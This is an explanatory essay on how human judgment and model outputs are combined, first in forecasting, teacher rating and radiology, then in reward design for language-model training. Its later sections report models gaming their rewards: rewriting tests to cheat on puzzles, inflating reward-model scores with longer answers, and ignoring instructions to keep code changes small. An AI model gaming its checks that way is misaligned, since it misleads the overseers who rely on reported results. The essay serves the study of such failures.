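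At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments to sales forecasts were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. At the retailer, the shares were 61% and 36%. Managers probably made bigger changes when they had better evidence, so a strict cap would weaken the adjustments most likely to contain information. An organisation could keep the cap for hunches and let people exceed it when they can name a fact that someone else can check.

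### Composite scores for teachers

Sales forecasts have an agreed target, the company's sales, but American school districts that wanted to rate teachers had to combine several measures without agreeing on what good teaching was.

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded, studied about 3,000 teachers who volunteered. It measured gains in their pupils' test scores, had trained observers rate their lessons, and surveyed their pupils. Its report *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) describes what happened when researchers combined these measures with different weights.

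The composite that best predicted gains on state tests gave most of the weight to a teacher's past gains on the same tests. But composites that gave those gains only 33% to 50% of the weight predicted state test gains nearly as well. They also predicted gains on other, more demanding tests somewhat better, and they produced teacher ratings that changed less from year to year than ratings based on test scores alone. The project recommended balanced weights for these reasons.

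The best weights depended strongly on the choice of target. Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, found that the best predictor of any measure usually gave most of the weight to that same measure. For example, past observation scores best predicted future observation scores, and test gains added little.

Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, conclude that the three measures capture different parts of teaching, so the data can't determine how much each should count. They report that ratings designed to predict test gains correlated at only about 0.4 with ratings designed to predict observation scores. If both ratings follow a bell curve, about 37% of teachers in the top half on one would be in the bottom half on the other.

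The formula for the best weights can't settle this disagreement, because when signals measure different qualities, the weights also depend on how much someone values each quality. A district could use the formula to reduce noise, but it would first have to decide what it wants from its teachers.

Rothstein and Mathis also question how well the composites predict anything. None correlated above about 0.25 with the next year's gains on the more demanding tests. To check whether better-rated teachers caused larger gains, the project had randomly assigned classes to teachers. The ratings predicted the average results well, at least in mathematics. But depending on the district, only about a quarter to two-thirds of the pupils had the teacher they were assigned, so the results are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests.

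The project's researchers warned that test gains could become less accurate if schools attached high stakes to them, because teachers might then teach to the test.

### Radiologists shown an AI's answer

Doctors increasingly see an AI's opinion before giving their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

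The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a patient with a condition a higher risk than a patient without it about 85% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' opinions would have raised that figure to 88%.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

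Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would have if taken at face value. They also treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, that is worrying. But if the radiologist already finds the X-ray highly suspicious, and the AI usually gives X-rays like that a 60% chance, then the 30% should make the radiologist less worried. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own will become more worried instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction was worrying by itself but reassuring given the radiologist's own view, or the reverse.

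### When a pair beats its better member

The radiologists weren't unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI alone.

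When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the same AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always accept the AI's answers.

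Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. There is a simpler possibility. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, and people may simply favour their own opinion. Suppose a person always gives their own view 70% of the weight, and the errors are independent:

| | Person's error variance | AI's error variance | Pair's error variance |
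|---|---|---|---|
| AI is better | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Person is better | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 |

The same habit makes the pair perform worse than its better member in the first row and better than both members in the second. The person doesn't need any skill at telling when the AI is right. If this explanation is correct, a person's help will become less useful as AI systems improve, unless the person learns to defer more often.

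The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions with a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 when creating content such as text or images, though that gain could have been due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Other research gives some reason for optimism. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss was no longer clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the original studies and found tentative signs that pairs did better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. Most of the studies didn't give people this feedback, and the forecasting companies' software gave managers no reliable way to see whether their adjustments had helped.

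An October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) nevertheless found much the same pattern with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could support the second comparison, because the other experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. The typical study can therefore show a company that AI helps its staff, but not whether the AI would do better without them.

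The studies vary widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. In small experiments, the higher of two scores also tends to overstate how well that person or formula really performs, so the true losses may be somewhat smaller. Where the law requires a person to decide, it is more useful to compare the mixture with people alone.

### Dividing the work

When each member of a pair does a different part of the work, the person doesn't have to weigh two opinions. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work this way, too few to show whether it helped. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work performed better relative to their better member than pairs that didn't, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

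Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI's prediction determined who diagnosed each patient. For one condition, clouding in the lungs, the AI would handle the cases where its prediction was confident, and radiologists would handle many of the rest. Even if missing a diagnosis were extremely harmful, the best policy would involve a radiologist in only about 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction. Compared with radiologists working alone, this policy would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 of the $10 cost of reading each patient's X-ray.

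Nobody has tried this policy on real patients. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases the AI found difficult. Like Alur and colleagues' X-ray study, the calculation misses any mistakes that radiologists share.

A breast-screening trial in Sweden, called MASAI, provides stronger evidence because it followed what happened to the patients. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's other group, an AI decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and also helped them detect suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women whom the researchers had randomly assigned to the two groups:

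| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that the new method is acceptably safe by that standard, but it doesn't show that the method reduces interval cancers.

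Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers mainly because it found more of them. The rates, applied to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, but it is somewhat reassuring that the share caught rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest kind.

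The new method also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

MASAI didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the AI and the experts together outperformed the better of the two alone. It also can't separate the effect of using the AI to choose the number of readers from the effect of using it to help them detect suspicious areas. But it shows that a hospital can let a formula allocate its experts' time, keep an expert on every case, and find more cancers with fewer readings.

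The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Setting | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of model and manager | Five business forecasting situations | Better than either alone every time | Each knew things that the other didn't |
| Free adjustment | Sales forecasts at four companies | Helped at three; upward changes often hurt | Optimism, and confusing forecasts with stock decisions |
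| Bounded adjustment | 192 students predicting grades | Less accurate than the formula, but more acceptable to users | The changes added more error than information |
| Weighted composite | About 3,000 teachers | Balanced weights predicted nearly as well and were more stable | Different measures offset each other's noise |
| AI's answer shown to an expert | 227 radiologists | No average gain | They undervalued the AI and overlooked shared evidence |
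| Human–AI pairs, usually with a person deciding | 106 experiments | Better than people, worse than the better member | People probably favoured their own view even when the AI was better |
| Cases divided between AI and expert | Calculation from the radiology data | Less harm from wrong decisions at about half the cost | Each case goes to whichever handles it better |
| AI chooses one reader or two and assists them | 105,934 women in breast screening | More cancers found with 44% less reading | Second readings go where they are most useful |

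## How mixed rewards have performed in AI training

A developer who mixes evaluator preferences with measured outcomes in a reward has to decide in advance how far to trust each, because a program will apply the same rule to every answer. DeepSeek mostly kept the two signals apart when it trained R1, using fixed rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests. Other developers combine them on the same task through a weighted sum, a gate that counts preferences only among correct answers, or routing that sends a person only the cases a machine is unsure of.

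### Four answers under each rule

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. A checking program gives each one a verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a reward model gives it a preference score s between 0 and 1. A weighted sum with weight w on the verdict is

reward = w × v + (1 − w) × s

If w is above 0.5, every passing answer beats every failing one. Below that, a failing answer can win if people like it enough.

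A gate gives the verdict priority whatever the preference scores are. Researchers have built gates in several ways:

- VARL multiplies the two numbers, so the reward is v × s.
- HERO keeps preference scores within narrow bands. Passing answers get between 1 − β and 1 + β, and failing ones get between −α and α. The answer with the highest preference score in each group gets the top of its band, and the one with the lowest gets the bottom.
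- G3PO sorts the answers by verdict and breaks ties by preference score. The answer in place k out of n then gets 2 − 4(k − 1)/(n − 1).

This is how they treat four invented answers:

| Answer | Checker | Preference score | Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | VARL | HERO, α = β = 0.1 | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Pass | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Curt | Pass | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
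| Charming | Fail | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.67 |
| Muddled | Fail | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.10 | −2.00 |

Unlike the gates, the weighted sum ranks the charming answer above the curt one. Among the gates, HERO makes the gap between the curt and charming answers four times the gap between the clear and curt ones, while G3PO makes the two gaps equal.

The gates also differ when all four answers fail. Training usually compares answers to the same question with each other, so the model would learn nothing from VARL's four zeros. HERO and G3PO would still give higher rewards to the answers with higher preference scores, so the model could still learn, but only from the reward model's scores.

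With routing, the developer accepts the checker's verdict if its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise asks a person. Suppose the threshold is 62%, and the checker is 55% confident about the charming answer and over 90% confident about the others. A person reads only the charming answer and finds that it is correct but was marked wrong because it gives a fraction instead of a decimal. With the corrected verdict, G3PO would rank the answers charming, clear, curt, muddled.

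### G3PO and the value of strict priority

Pronesti and colleagues tested G3PO on small language models in three subjects: mathematics, medical questions, and spotting flaws that could bias a clinical trial. The preference score came from a process reward model, which rates the reasoning as well as the final answer. They also trained models on each signal alone:

| Reward | Mathematics | Medical questions | Flaws in trials |
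|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Process score only | 37.1% | Unusable output | 54.7% |
| G3PO | 42.1% | 65.2% | 59.5% |

In mathematics, Pronesti and colleagues also tried weighted sums, which scored 36.0% with a weight of 0.2 on correctness, 37.5% with 0.5 and 39.5% with 0.8. They attribute G3PO's better result to the strict priority it gives correctness. But if process scores lie between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.8 also puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, in the same order as G3PO, so strict priority can't be the whole explanation. G3PO's 2.6-point lead over that weighting probably comes from the even spacing of its ranks, or from chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single run.

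Training for three times as long showed that a gate doesn't stop a model from gaming the preference score. The average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 under G3PO and from 0.65 to 0.91 under an equally weighted sum, and answers about doubled in length under both. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points under G3PO and 1.6 under the sum.

### HERO and two estimates of correctness

Researchers at Meta designed HERO for problems where a checker often rejects correct answers because of their format. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) first compares several checkers with a reward model on 750 answers to such problems. The best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. With a lenient cutoff, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Because the two made different mistakes, combining them could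 help.

They then trained a small model on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard to check, and tested it on both kinds:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
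| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

On one benchmark of hard-to-check problems, weighted sums scored 60.2% to 61.4%, about the same as the checker alone, while HERO scored 73.2%. HERO also gives extra weight to problems where preference scores vary widely. Without that feature it scored 69.4%, so the bands account for most of its lead. Spreading out the rewards for failing answers helped more than doing so for passing answers, perhaps because some failing answers were correct or nearly correct.

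When Tao and colleagues used the reward model without the checker on hard-to-check problems, the reward kept rising while accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150.

HERO didn't win every comparison. With a different starting model, it scored 28.4% on one benchmark, below the 31.6% from training with the checker alone. Its reward model also learned from answers whose correctness a program could check, so it had little to do with taste. HERO therefore shows that a second, noisier estimate of correctness can improve training, but it provides no evidence about what people's preferences add.

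### VARL and resemblance to human work

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used examples of human work instead of ratings. Its method, VARL, trains a second model, called a discriminator, to tell people's work from the AI's. The reward for a correct answer is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a person produced it. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick that fools it at first may stop working.

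On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%. A model trained only to pass the tests was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. VARL's changes were about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small changes but didn't improve accuracy.

The story-writing task had no measured outcome, so an AI judge compared each story with one written by a person, and its choice replaced the verdict. VARL raised the model's win rate in these comparisons from 2% to 22%, according to a different AI judge. Training on the first judge's choices alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of those written by people. Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator summaries of each story's plot, style and tone,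 because a discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on their length.

The third task was a set of number puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the tests. Versions trained only to pass the tests cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The examples for this task came from another AI model, and a tenth of them contained cheating, so human judgment played little part in the result.

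Multiplying the two signals made a large difference here. Suppose an answer passes the rewritten tests, but the discriminator gives it only a 2% chance of being genuine. VARL gives it a reward of 0.02, because a low score on either signal makes the product low. Given the same scores, HERO would give it at least 0.9 and G3PO would rank it above every honest failure, because only the checker can reject an answer in those methods. When Damani and colleagues added the two signals instead, cheating still earned a reward and VARL's advantage on the puzzles shrank. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

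### A gate in a commercial product

The Chinese social media platform RedNote uses a gated reward to train the model behind its AI search. To keep easy points from making up for factual errors, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, divide the criteria into bottom-line checks, such as factual support, and softer qualities, such as putting the main answer first. Fixed rules and AI judges score them all, and human experts' ratings help to calibrate the judges. The reward is

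(s₁ × s₂ × … × s_m)^(1/m) × U

where s₁ to s_m are the scores on the m bottom-line checks and U is a weighted average of the softer qualities. A zero on any check would make the whole reward zero, which can make training unstable, so Wu and colleagues add a small constant to each check's score and rescale it.

That adjustment makes the gate less strict than it looks, and each check has less effect as developers add more. With a constant of 0.01, an answer that completely fails one check and passes the others keeps 21% of its reward if there are three checks and 63% if there are ten.

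In a live trial, the rate of what RedNote counts as valid consumption of answers rose by 1.03%, and the rate of repeated searches fell by 2.81%. The trial used the existing product as its baseline, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Routing can also reduce the cost of collecting preferences. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has an AI model choose between the two answers in every comparison, then trains a reward model on those choices. If the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one, the choice was probably a mistake. The method automatically reverses the most extreme of these choices and sends the next most doubtful group to people. It then trains a new reward model, counting people's choices several times and leaving out doubtful AI choices, and repeats the process.

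On a dataset of conversations, this raised agreement with human choices from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the data. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels, and an AI judge compared their answers with those of the same model before this training:

| Source of labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
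| AI, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people labelling a doubtful 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than the full set of human labels, possibly because the method filters out some inconsistent human choices. But both signals are preferences, so the experiment shows how to predict people's choices cheaply, not how to balance them against a measured outcome.

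Google DeepMind tested routing on whether sentences written by its Gemini model were factually accurate, which is a question with a right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checker judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with the most common one. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

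On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people's advantage of about 11 points applied to only 15% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing the results, so the gain would be slightly smaller on new data, though a range of other thresholds also raised accuracy.

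They then showed people some of the AI's work. Its search results and quotations from sources raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so it helped little overall. The raters later improved with practice, and the quotations stopped helping. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Like the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions, they did better when they and the AI judged separate cases than when the AI gave them its opinion.

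The second opinion can also come from another AI system. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send doubtful cases to a more capable and more expensive AI judge. This may save people's time, but it also removes their independent check on any bias the two AI systems share.

### What the final tests could detect

Several of these studies compared a mixture with both of its ingredients, but they measured success in very different ways:

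| Study | Compared with | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Pronesti and colleagues (G3PO) | Each signal alone; weighted sums | Correct answers; a rubric applied by an AI judge |
| Tao and colleagues (HERO) | Each signal alone; weighted sums | Correct answers |
| Damani and colleagues (VARL) | Each signal alone | Tests passed and size of changes; an AI judge for stories |
| Wu and colleagues (RedNote) | Existing product | Users' behaviour |
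| Xu and colleagues (RLTHF) | AI labels alone; human labels alone | An AI judge |
| Jain and colleagues (fact-checking) | AI alone; people alone | Labels from high-quality human raters |

HERO's tests and most of G3PO's counted only correct answers, so they didn't measure whether preferences made the answers clearer or more useful. This matters because Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than similar models trained with a preference reward.

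Pronesti and colleagues also ran one broader test, on 2,242 open-ended medical questions. G3PO met 48.1% of the weighted rubric criteria, compared with 45.4% for rewarding correctness alone and 19.1% for rewarding the process score alone. This suggests that the gate improved other parts of the responses as well as the final answers, though only one AI judge applied the rubric.

Studies in this area rarely use people as the final judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind comparison in which non-experts preferred the trained model's answers 50.7% of the time and the untrained model's 8.7% of the time, with ties making up the rest. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers 63.3% of the time and the untrained model's 13.3%. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, it doesn't show which part of the reward helped. A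 better test would have people judge a gated model's answers against those of models trained on each signal alone, also in a blind comparison.

The gates mostly did better than either of their components alone, whereas human–AI pairs usually did worse than the better partner alone. One likely reason is that a program applies a gate consistently, without a person's tendency to favour their own opinion. The comparison probably overstates the gates' advantage, because the designers of each gate were testing their own method.

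### Who should hold the veto?

In G3PO and HERO, an answer that fails the measured test can't outrank one that passes, however much people like the failing answer. In OpenAI's launch reviews since the GPT-4o rollback, human judgment can also block a launch.

Giving a checker a veto makes sense when its rejections are reliable, as they are when a test shows that a patch crashes. The approvals of HERO's best checker were trustworthy, but its figures imply that about a quarter of its rejections on hard-to-check problems were mistaken. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that G3PO passes such errors straight into training, whereas a weighted sum would let the preference score partly compensate.

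Mistaken approvals are harder to notice. Suppose a checker's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 54% to 48%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no analysis of the answers and the checker's verdicts alone can reliably detect this, because the training record would look the same if every passing answer were correct.

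Someone has to examine passing answers using information the checker lacks. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues found that auditing some of the passing answers and using the results to correct the training reduced errors and raised correctness. Sending people only the checker's low-confidence cases isn't enough, because a checker can be confidently wrong. A developer should also send them a random sample of its high-confidence cases.

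Letting human judgment override measured results suits release decisions better than everyday training. A company makes few releases, so its testers can spend days on each, and a bad release can do far more harm than a delay. If the testers' opinions were kept out of the reward, training can't have taught the model to impress them. Training involves millions of answers, so a reward model would have to judge them instead of the testers, and the model being trained could learn to exploit it.

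Requiring work to pass both signals, as VARL does, catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. Suppose a measure and a judge each pass 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both then lets through 81% of the good candidates and 4% of the bad ones. This makes sense when a company is deciding whether to launch a model that could do serious harm, but less sense when it is choosing between harmless changes to the model's tone.
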